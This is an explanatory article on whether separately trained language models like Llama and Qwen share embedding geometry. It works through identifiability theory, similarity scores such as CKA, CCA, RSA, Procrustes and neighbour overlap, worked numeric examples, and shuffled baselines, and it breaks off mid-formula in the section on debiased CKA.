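# Do different language models share the same embedding geometry, and can t-SNE plots show it?

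## What an embedding space is and what it means for two to match

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text inside a language model. Training tends to give nearby vectors to items that occur in similar contexts, so a collection of embeddings has a geometry in which related items often form clusters and others lie far apart. Researchers call the whole arrangement an embedding space, and for more than a decade they have asked whether separately trained models arrive at the same one.

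The question often arises when someone compares plots of the vectors for a few hundred words from two models, such as one in Meta's Llama series and one in Alibaba's Qwen series. Each plot is made with t-SNE, a method that draws the vectors in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours close together. If both plots show a cluster of numbers and another of animals, the two models may well organise words alike. But a model holds several kinds of vector, and "alike" can mean anything from an exact copy to a rough sorting into the same groups.

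### Tables, hidden states and whole texts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and the list of all possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. Llama and Qwen have different vocabularies, but both derive partly from the open-source tokenizer tiktoken. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes how Alibaba started with a tiktoken vocabulary, added Chinese and other non-English words, and split numbers into single digits, for a total of about 152,000 tokens. Meta combined 100,000 tiktoken tokens with 28,000 more for languages other than English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Many tokens therefore have the same spelling in both models, so a researcher can pair a token's vector in one model with its vector in the other. Some tokens can't be paired this way because, for example,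 Qwen splits 450 into three tokens and has no single vector to pair with a Llama token for that number.

The model begins by looking up each token in its token table (the input embedding matrix), which holds one learned vector per token. The row for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Each layer then adds something to the vector:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

Here h₀ is the row from the token table and Fᵢ is the computation of layer i, which also draws on the earlier tokens in the text. The running result, called the hidden state, depends on context, so "bank" now has a different vector in each sentence and at each layer. The model multiplies the last hidden state with every row of its output table (the unembedding matrix) to get one score, or logit, for each possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. A text embedding is a single vector for a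 whole passage. It comes from pooling hidden states, for instance by averaging them, or from a dedicated embedding model.

Some models, called tied models, use one matrix as both token table and output table. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the Qwen2 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters as tied and those with 7 and 72 billion as untied. Both arrangements are common. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 101 of 291 audited open repositories were tied and 190 were untied.

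This matters because the two tables of an untied model can become very different, and Liu and colleagues describe one way this happens. If a token never appears in the training text, its row in the token table receives no learning signal, but weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, still shrinks that row. In one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, 250 rows ended up with lengths of about 3 × 10⁻¹². The same token's row in the output table keeps receiving a signal, because every prediction involves the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for tokens that the tokenizer can produce in 67 of the 190 untied repositories, including Llama-3.1-8B, and in none of the tied ones. A comparison of token tables by angle ignores length, so it counts these rows like any others, although their directions come only from random initialisation.

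Two models can match in one kind of vector but not in another. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that the untied Llama 3 models closely resemble others in their family in the output table but not in the token table. Whether hidden states match can also depend on the layer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted maps between the hidden states of different models, including Llama and Qwen, and found that the maps worked only at the last one or two layers.

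### Why raw coordinates tell nothing

Comparing vectors from two models by subtracting one from the other, coordinate by coordinate, usually fails because the vectors have different numbers of coordinates. A Qwen2 vector has between 896 and 8,192, depending on the size of the model, and a vector in the largest Llama 3 model has 16,384. Even if the numbers matched, subtraction would not help much, because nothing makes coordinate 17 in one model correspond to coordinate 17 in another.

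An example with four made-up tokens in two dimensions illustrates the problem. Model B's embeddings are model A's rotated by 90 degrees. Model C's are model A's with the horizontal coordinates divided by eight.

| Token | Model A | Model B (A turned) | Model C (A squeezed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.125, 1) |
| dog | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (0.125, 2) |
| three | (5, 1) | (−1, 5) | (0.625, 1) |
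| four | (5, 2) | (−2, 5) | (0.625, 2) |

Every pair of tokens is the same distance apart in A as in B. For example, "cat" is 1 unit from "dog" and 4 units from "three" in both. Comparing raw coordinates would not show this match, because each token's vector in A is at a right angle to its vector in B.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating a transformer's entire internal space need not change its output. Their method multiplies the token table by a rotation, undoes the rotation at the entrance to each block of the network, applies it again at the exit, and undoes it a last time in the output table. The normalisation between blocks must also be compatible with the rotation. RMSNorm, the version that Llama and Qwen use, divides a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change, and then applies learned scale factors, which can be moved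 into the neighbouring weights beforehand. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so a model that uses it must be rewritten before the rotation, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make Llama 2 models easier to compress by rotating them. A few coordinates in the original hidden states had far larger values than the rest. The rotation removed these outliers and did not itself change the model's output.

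Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates stand out in trained models, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary in every respect. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for each coordinate. Training therefore makes some coordinates distinctive, even though the choice of axes is arbitrary as far as the model's output goes. This does not show which coordinate of a Llama model corresponds to which coordinate of a Qwen model, so a comparison has to rest on relations inside each model, such as whether "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "three".

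### Four things "the same geometry" can mean

People who say that two models share a geometry may have any of these claims in mind:

- *Same shape.* A rotation or reflection, together with a shift and one overall change of scale, carries one set of points onto the other. All distances agree up to a common factor. Models A and B have the same shape.
- *Same up to a linear map.* The map may also stretch, squeeze or shear, by different amounts in different directions. Whatever a linear classifier can read from one set, another linear classifier can read from the other, but distances and angles may change. Models A and C stand in this relation.
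- *Same neighbours.* Each item has the same k nearest items in both models, for some stated k such as 10. Distant items may lie anywhere.
- *Same groups.* Numbers sit with numbers and animals with animals. Inside each group the order may be scrambled.

Two spaces with the same shape also match in all the other senses. Spaces with the same neighbours normally have the same groups too, because a tight cluster is a set of items that are mostly one another's neighbours. But two spaces can have the same groups without having the same neighbours. For example, shuffling the animals within their cluster changes which animals are neighbours but keeps the cluster intact.

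The linear claim does not fit neatly into this order because it is weaker than the same-shape claim but guarantees neither the same neighbours nor the same groups. A single invertible linear map connects models A and C, but the nearest token to "cat" is "dog" in A and "three" in C, where it is only half a unit away. In C, the two natural clusters are now "cat" with "three" and "dog" with "four". Shared neighbours do not guarantee a linear map either. Evenly spaced points on a straight line and on a gentle arc have the same neighbours, but no invertible linear map turns one into the other.

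Two t-SNE plots can show roughly the same groups, but that doesn't establish that the two embedding spaces have the same shape. Neither the groups nor the shape is likely to match exactly for two real models, so the practical question is how closely each matches.

### The case for expecting a match

The simplest argument for expecting a match is that the models learn the same task, predicting the next token, from similar material. Texts about cats and dogs resemble each other no matter who collects them. But the extent to which two models' training data overlap is usually unknown. Lee and colleagues could only assume a large overlap even for models in the same family.

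The idea is older than large language models. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text. They plotted the words for numbers and animals in two dimensions, rotated the plots by hand to make the similarity clearer, and saw similar arrangements. A test on unseen words gave stronger evidence than the plots. They fitted a linear map on the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations, then applied it to the next 1,000. With large news corpora, the correct Spanish word ranked first for 53 percent of the words and in the top five for 75 percent, which a chance resemblance would not produce. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) later showed that a single linear map is only an approximation, since the best map varied between neighbourhoods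 of words, and varied more the further apart they were.

For language models there is also a theorem. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that compute the probability of a next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. In a language model, f(x) is the last hidden state and g(y) is the row for y in the output table. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and every token. Take two candidate tokens a and b and divide their probabilities. The sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

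(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

If the vectors have M coordinates, one chooses M pairs of tokens and stacks the resulting equations into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the difference vectors. When both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A contains only entries from the output tables, so it is the same for every text, and the two models' hidden states agree up to a linear map. This requires suitable token pairs to exist, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The condition is easy to meet when the vocabulary is much larger than the width. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with at most a few thousand coordinates.

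They tested the idea on the four published sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. Across the four models, the last hidden states were much closer to linearly related than those of three earlier layers, which fits the theorem. In separate experiments with image models, more data and larger networks also brought the representations closer to a linear relation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to representations that agree only within some error, and reports that off-the-shelf pretrained models agree in this way.

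The theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to any true structure behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) draws this distinction. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a separate, broader conjecture that models converge as they grow.

### Reasons for doubt

Llama and Qwen do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem allows two networks to differ in depth and design, but it requires the same vocabulary, the same width and identical predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that independently trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions, even on the same data. The theorem also covers only the last hidden state and the output table, not the middle layers or the token table of an untied model. It guarantees agreement only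 up to a linear map, and such a map may preserve none of the islands, as model C shows.

Nearly identical predictions do not guarantee nearly matching representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which training on next-token prediction in effect reduces. They built pairs of models whose gap is arbitrarily small but whose representations no linear map can align.

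In the construction, every row of the output table has the same, very large length, and each text's hidden state is closer in direction to the row for its correct next token than to any other row. A second model has the same rows assigned to different tokens, with the hidden states moved to match. As the rows grow longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same token, so their predictions become indistinguishable even though the clusters of hidden states have swapped places. In practice, image classifiers with similarly good performance on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, also sometimes had quite dissimilar representations. On synthetic data, however, wider networks had more similar representations, which is some reason to be more hopeful that large models' representations will be alike.

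The 2026 paper shows that if two models' logits are close, and not only their probabilities, then their last hidden states must be close to linearly related. It bounds the squared distance between the logits by the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is a floor under every probability that either model assigns. Qwen2 has 151,646 tokens, so τ cannot exceed 1/151,646 and the factor is more than 80 million. Two models could therefore agree on almost every prediction and still have a KL divergence far too large for this bound to guarantee anything about their geometry.

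## Scores that compare two sets of vectors

Theory doesn't settle how closely Llama and Qwen match, so researchers have to measure it. There are at least two dozen scores for this, and they can disagree. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt observed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that widely used scores disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialisation learn similar representations. Much of the disagreement arises because different scores test different claims, so researchers have to decide which claim to test before they choose a score.

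All the scores below compare two matrices, X and Y, built from n items that both models have, such as shared tokens. Each row of X is the first model's vector for one item, and the corresponding row of Y is the second model's vector for the same item. The two matrices can usually have different numbers of columns. Most scores also need centring, which means subtracting each column's average so that the mean of the points lies at the origin.

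To interpret a score, it is necessary to know which changes to the vectors leave it the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists six kinds of change that may not affect a score: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting the points, rescaling them all by one factor, shifting them, applying any invertible linear map, and combining such a map with a shift. If a change does not affect a score, the score cannot detect a difference of that kind between two models.

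Four points are enough to see the consequences. Y is X with the first axis stretched by a factor of 3.

| Item | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| east | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| west | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| north | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| south | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In X the points form a square with sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2. In Y they form a flattened diamond with sides of 3.16, where east and west are 6 apart and north and south are still 2 apart. Both sets are already centred.

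### Correlating the distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances. One computes the distance between every pair of items in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

Rotating, reflecting or shifting a set of vectors doesn't change the ordinary distances between them, and an overall difference in scale doesn't change the correlation. In the example, the distances are 2, 2, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 and 1.41 for X, and 6, 2, 3.16, 3.16, 3.16 and 3.16 for Y. Their Pearson correlation is 0.32, and their Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0. North and south are tied with east and west as the most distant pair in X, but north and south are the closest pair in Y.

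The choice of distance can matter even more than the choice of correlation. Lee and colleagues compared token tables by correlating cosine similarities, which depend on the angles between vectors but not their lengths. In the example, this correlation is exactly 1 because the stretch lengthens the vectors for east and west without changing any angle, though it would change angles for points off the axes. Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is, so shifting all the vectors can alter the result. A reported "RSA score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance and correlation were used.

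### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products. After centring, one computes the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which gives an n × n table, and does the same for Y. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. An equivalent formula avoids building the tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, YᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 36 + 4 = 40. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 18 and 2, so the denominator is √8 × √328, or about 51.2. The score is 40/51.2, about 0.78.

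Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and overall scale, and it reaches 1 only when the two sets have the same shape. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a centred form of RSA. In their usual forms, the two can still give different results, and *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found only a moderate correlation between linear CKA and Spearman RSA.

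Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another similarity measure, called a kernel. The common RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), shrinks quickly as the distance d between two items grows. With a small σ, only close pairs count, which makes CKA a more local score.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the items. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one model has no directions left. If the correlations are ρ₁ to ρₚ, a common summary is their average:

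CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

The weights can undo any stretch or shear, so applying an invertible linear map doesn't change the CCA score. In the example, a weight of 1/3 on Y's first coordinate recovers X's first coordinate, and the second coordinates already agree. Both correlations are 1, and so is the score.

Real vectors contain many weak directions that may be mostly noise, and CCA counts them as much as the strong ones. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each set to its strongest directions, keeping enough to explain, say, 99 percent of the variance, and then applies CCA. The result can depend on the cut-off. A 99 percent cut-off keeps both of Y's axes, but an 85 percent cut-off keeps only the first, which accounts for 18/20 (90 percent) of the variance. The score is still 1 because that axis correlates perfectly with a direction in X, but the reduced Y no longer separates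 north from south.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes alignment lays one set of points over the other and measures what is left over. One centres both sets, divides each by its total length ‖·‖, and finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings YQ closest to X. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best choice is Q = VUᵀ, and the remaining distance satisfies

‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

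where the σs are the diagonal entries of Σ. When the models have different widths, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower one.

In the example, the points already line up as well as any rotation could make them. The singular values before rescaling are 6 and 2, and the total lengths are 2 and √20, so the sum in brackets is 8/8.94, about 0.89. This sum is 1 for a perfect match and can serve as a similarity score. The distance is about 0.46.

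Some versions leave out the rescaling. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the score 1 − ‖X − YQ‖/‖Y‖ on centred but unscaled vectors. This score is 0.37 here because it also counts Y's larger size.

Once both sets are rescaled, the same changes leave Procrustes and CKA unaffected, but the two methods score imperfect matches differently. Suppose the cross-covariance matrix of the two sets has singular values 6 and 2. Procrustes adds these values, while CKA adds their squares, 36 and 4. The stronger axis therefore contributes 75 percent of the sum in Procrustes and 90 percent in CKA.

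### Neighbours and local weights

Neighbour overlap, or mKNN, uses only the identity of nearby items. For each item i one lists its k nearest neighbours in X and in Y, counts how many appear in both lists, and averages:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Changing the distances doesn't affect this score as long as each item's distances stay in the same order. In the example with k = 2, east and west have north and south as their neighbours in both sets. North's neighbours in X are east and west, but in Y its nearest neighbour is south, followed by a tie between east and west. North therefore keeps one of its two neighbours, as does south, and the score is 0.75. With so few points, even unrelated vectors would share two-thirds of their neighbours on average, so a real comparison needs many more items.

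The value of k is meaningful only relative to n, the number of items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that adding items while holding k fixed moves the k-th nearest neighbour closer, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale. A score with k = 10 on 1,000 tokens is therefore not directly comparable with one using the same k on 100,000 tokens.

Neighbour overlap also fully counts a shared neighbour that is close in one model and much further away in the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. It divides each model's distances by their 90th percentile, then weights each shared neighbour by exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y|/τ), where d_X and d_Y are the neighbour's scaled distances in the two models. A large τ gives the ordinary score, and a small τ counts only neighbours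 whose two distances nearly agree.

Another local comparison looks at how each item sits among its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used locally linear embedding, which approximates an item's vector by a weighted sum of its k nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. The best weights are

wᵢ = Cᵢ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀCᵢ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones and Cᵢ is the k × k table of dot products between the differences "item i minus neighbour". One computes the weights in each model, fills in zeros for all other items, and takes the cosine between the two lists for each item. Rotating, shifting or rescaling a whole space does not change the weights, and neither does moving distant neighbourhoods relative to one another.

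With k = 2, the best approximation to north in X weights east and west equally. In Y, if east wins the tie with west, the best approximation gives south a weight of 0.8 and east a weight of 0.2. The cosine between the two lists of weights is 0.17 for north and for south. East and west keep the same weights in X and Y, so their cosines are 1, and the average over the four items is 0.59.

### One stretch, eight answers

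The same pair of point sets has now produced scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | Value for X and Y |
|---|---|
| CCA and SVCCA | 1 |
| RSA, cosine similarity, Pearson | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity, rescaled | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.75 |
| Reconstruction weights, k = 2 | 0.59 |
| RSA, ordinary distance, Pearson | 0.32 |
| RSA, ordinary distance, Spearman | 0 |

All of these values are correct. The stretch is an invertible linear map, so CCA finds a perfect match. But the stretch also changes the shape, which lowers the CKA and Procrustes scores, and brings north and south closer to each other than to anything else, which lowers the neighbour scores. The scores also use different scales, so a CKA of 0.78 and a neighbour overlap of 0.75 do not mean the same amount of agreement.

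Shi and colleagues order several of these criteria from strictest to loosest: the same distances, the same distances up to a common scale, the same order of all distances, the same ranking of the other items by distance from each item, and the same sets of nearest neighbours. An exact match on one criterion guarantees a match on the looser ones but not on the stricter ones. Applying an increasing function to all the distances, for example one that compresses the large ones, leaves every neighbour set unchanged but can lower CKA, in extreme cases almost to zero.

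Training can produce such a bend. Shi and colleagues analysed two idealised contrastive learners, which learn to place matching items close together and others far apart. Both learn the same relation, but they minimise different objectives. As the training data grow, a squared distance D in one learner comes to correspond to 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant of the model. Their neighbour sets then agree exactly, but CKA stays below 1 however large the training set is. Several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the assumptions of the analysis, so such a bend is only a possible explanation when two language models have a high neighbour overlap and a low CKA.

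### Why CKA displaced canonical correlation

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued for CKA over CCA and SVCCA, which were then common tools for comparing neural networks. Its most general objection applies to every score that stays the same when the vectors go through an invertible linear map. If each model's vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items, and no item's vector is a weighted sum of the others, then some linear map carries one model's vectors onto the other's, so the score must be the same for every pair of models. The smallest Qwen2 model has 896 coordinates, so with 300 words, CCA between its token table and a larger model's would be 1, even if random numbers replaced one of the tables.

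They also argued that the amount of variance along a direction is informative. Networks trained from different random starting points developed similar high-variance directions. Gradient descent is also sensitive to stretching, since in simple linear cases it learns along the high-variance directions first. A score that ignores stretching gives the same result whether two networks agree only in their highest-variance directions or only in their lowest-variance ones.

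Their main experiment used ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different random initialisations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, expecting it to be at the same depth. With linear CKA, it was at the same depth 99.3 percent of the time. With CCA, the figure was 1.4 or 10.6 percent, depending on whether one averages the correlations or their squares, which is no better than guessing. With SVCCA, it was at most 15.1 percent.

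This is strong evidence for that kind of network, but weaker evidence for language models. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind Llama and Qwen, all the scores did reasonably well, and two of them, including one form of CCA, did slightly better than the rest. The objection about having too few items matters more for comparing language models, because it holds for any architecture.

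### How CKA can mislead

Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA amounts to CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance it explains in the two models. This weighting is useful when weak directions are noise, but it can also let a few strong directions determine the score. Deleting the second axis from Y gives north and south the same vector, yet CKA between the original Y and the reduced copy is 0.99. Ding and colleagues found the same effect in real networks, where removing low-variance directions hardly changed CKA even when it clearly lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the vectors.

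Two models can therefore have a high CKA even if they share little more than the same groups of words. For example, if we swap the vectors of "cat" and "dog" in model A from the earlier table, the CKA between the original and the swapped version is 0.996. Nearly all of that score comes from the distance between the animals and the numbers, rather than from how the words are arranged within each group.

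Outliers have the opposite effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of vectors, copied it, and worked out what happens to CKA when part of the copy moves far away in one direction. If only one of the n vectors moves, the score approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average squared length) · √PR

where x is the vector's original position, measured from the centre, and PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions hold most of the variance. For X, moving only "east" away gives 1/3 × 1 × √2, or about 0.47. For 1,000 vectors of equal length and a participation ratio of 10, the limit is about 0.003, even though 999 of the vectors are identical in the two sets.

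Language models contain extreme values, such as the outlier coordinates in Llama 2's hidden states. Centring removes the part of such a coordinate that is constant across items, but the part that varies can still dominate the CKA score. It therefore helps to check how much of the variance the top few directions hold, and to recompute CKA without the longest vectors.

Davari and colleagues also showed that CKA can change when the network's behaviour does not. If a group of vectors moves in a direction that the next layer's weights do not use, the network computes the same output, but CKA may drop sharply. The same can happen when two classes move further apart while one linear classifier still separates them with the same margin. They also optimised networks for a chosen CKA value, and could make it high or low without substantially changing the networks' behaviour.

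Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way, so they penalised similarity to an earlier network. With CKA as the penalty, a network could keep a rotated copy of the old solution and lower its score by adding strong, irrelevant activity in many other dimensions. They calculated that CKA then falls to at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared solution and n is the number of items. With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 items, that limit is about 0.1.

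A linear regression from the noisy network to the earlier one would still predict the earlier one perfectly, so the penalty uses that regression. The direction matters, because a regression from the earlier network to the noisy one would fail. Likewise, even if Llama and Qwen had a low CKA, one model could still contain much of the other's structure alongside something else.

### Tests with known answers

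CKA's weaknesses do not show that another score is better. Comparing scores fairly requires models whose similarity is known in advance. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind, with 24 scores, 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering graphs, language and images.

Two of its six tests check whether less similar representations come with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of models trained under different conditions. The labels may be partly random, the data may contain shortcuts that give the label away, or the amount of data augmentation may vary. A good score should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The last test checks whether layers of a network become less similar the further apart they are.

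No score ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It is a variant of neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists.

Even within language, the best measure depended on the test. In one set of results for BERT, an older language model, tested on sentences from film reviews, CKA was better than Jaccard similarity at recognising models trained on random labels (0.59 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect), but Jaccard was better at recognising models that relied on shortcuts (0.64 against 0.38). On the random-label test, scaling both sets of vectors to the same total length lowered the score for Procrustes distance from 0.86 to 0.49, which suggests that the size of the vectors held information about how the models had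 been trained.

These results give reasonable support for including CKA in a study of language models, but only modest support for relying on it alone. The benchmark's language models were BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned to classify text. The tests compared models with the same architecture, mostly at the last layer. They did not compare separately developed families such as Llama and Qwen, or test whether a score distinguishes a shared shape from shared neighbours.

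### Choosing a score

To test the claim of shared groups directly, one can cluster each model's vectors separately, in the full space, and compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often the groupings agree on whether two items belong together, corrected for chance. None of the scores above tests this claim directly. They match the other three claims more closely, although each raw value still needs a baseline from unrelated data.

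| Claim | Suitable score | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape | Procrustes distance or linear CKA; Spearman RSA if only the order of distances matters | Outliers and a few strong directions can decide CKA; rescaling changes Procrustes |
| Same up to a linear map | CCA or SVCCA; a linear fit tested on unseen items | Needs many more items than coordinates |
| Same neighbours | Neighbour overlap; reconstruction weights for the arrangement among neighbours | Depends on k and on the number of items |
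| Same groups | Adjusted Rand index on separately found clusters | Depends on the clustering method and the number of clusters |

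## How high a score must be to mean anything

In the four-point example, the CKA of 0.78 between the square and the flattened diamond is no evidence that the correct pairing matters, even though the score looks high. The points can be re-paired at random, so that "east" in X may go with "north" in Y. Of the 24 possible pairings, eight, including the correct one, give 0.78 and the other sixteen give 0.39, for an average of 0.52.

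The average over random pairings is the score's chance level, or shuffled baseline. For embeddings with thousands of coordinates, this baseline can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so two studies that both report a CKA of 0.6 may have found different amounts of similarity above chance.

### Why unrelated vectors can score 0.80

Suppose X and Y each contain n vectors, one per item, with d coordinates per vector. Every coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so the two sets of vectors are unrelated. CKA compares two tables of dot products. The diagonal entries of each table are the items' squared lengths, which are about d. The other entries are dot products between different items. They are negative as often as positive, and their typical size is √d.

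The numerator of CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Away from the diagonal the products cancel on average. On the diagonal there are n products of about d² each, so the sum is about nd². The denominator depends on the squared entries of each table. The n diagonal entries contribute about d² each and the roughly n² others contribute about d each, for a total of nd² + n²d. Hence

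CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

Unrelated vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 3 8B, have a CKA of about 0.80 on 1,000 tokens and 0.17 on 20,000. For n tokens and two different widths d₁ and d₂, the chance level is the square root of the product of d₁/(n + d₁) and d₂/(n + d₂).

Linear CKA is the same as an older measure called the RV coefficient, so statisticians knew of the problem long before anyone compared language models. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes a simulation with 20 items and 100 variables in each set. The coefficient was 0.85 when the simulated correlation between the sets was zero, and it rose only to 0.99 as the correlation increased.

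Width also inflates the score when the two models share something. Suppose each coordinate in Y has a correlation of ρ with the matching coordinate in X and is otherwise random. With unlimited items, CKA would be ρ², but with n items the calculation above gives (nρ² + d)/(n + d). For ρ = 0.5, the true value is 0.25. With 1,000 items and 4,096 coordinates, the score is 0.85, barely more than the 0.80 for unrelated vectors. Gröger and colleagues proved that in this setting the score tends to 1 as the width grows, however weak the correlation.

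### Effective dimension replaces width

Real embeddings do not spread their variance evenly over all coordinates, so d/(n + d) usually overstates their chance level. What matters is the participation ratio, or effective dimension. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a model's principal directions, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and d if d directions share it equally. Josse and Holmes give an exact formula for the average score over all re-pairings, which Shi and colleagues state for CKA:

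average shuffled CKA = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

The square has a participation ratio of 2 and the diamond has 1.22, so the formula gives 0.52, the same value found by trying all 24 pairings. It also agrees with the earlier formula. A sample of 1,000 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates each has a participation ratio of about 804 instead of 4,096, and dividing by 999 gives 0.80 again.

If two token tables each had a participation ratio of 50, the chance level for 1,000 tokens would be only 0.05. But the ratio varies between models and between layers, and a single outlier coordinate can pull it towards 1, so one has to compute the chance level from the vectors themselves. Tables of random numbers with the same shape usually spread over far more directions than real embeddings do, so they give too high a chance level.

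### Scores with a simpler chance level

The neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), whatever the vectors are. After a random re-pairing, an item's k neighbours in the second model are a random choice from the n − 1 other items, so each of its neighbours in the first model has probability k/(n − 1) of being among them.

| Items | CKA, random numbers, d = 4,096 | CKA, participation ratio of 50 | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
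|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 20,000 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

A small neighbour overlap can be far above chance. Shi and colleagues compared vision models with language models on image–caption pairs, using k = 10. As the number of pairs rose from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the chance level fell from 0.039 to 0.0006. The overlap therefore rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

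RSA has a chance level of 0 because correlation subtracts the average distance and the calculation leaves out each item's distance to itself. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA stayed near 0 at every width, while Procrustes-based similarity rose with width, much as CKA did.

### Debiased CKA and its limits

In the derivation above, the whole chance score came from the diagonals. These match however one shuffles the items, because an item's dot product with itself is always large and positive. Debiased CKA therefore sets both diagonals to zero. It also corrects for a smaller bias from centring, which makes the entries of each table slightly dependent on one another. If K and L are the two tables with zeros on the diagonal, the numerator becomes

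H(K, L) = [T + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2R / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

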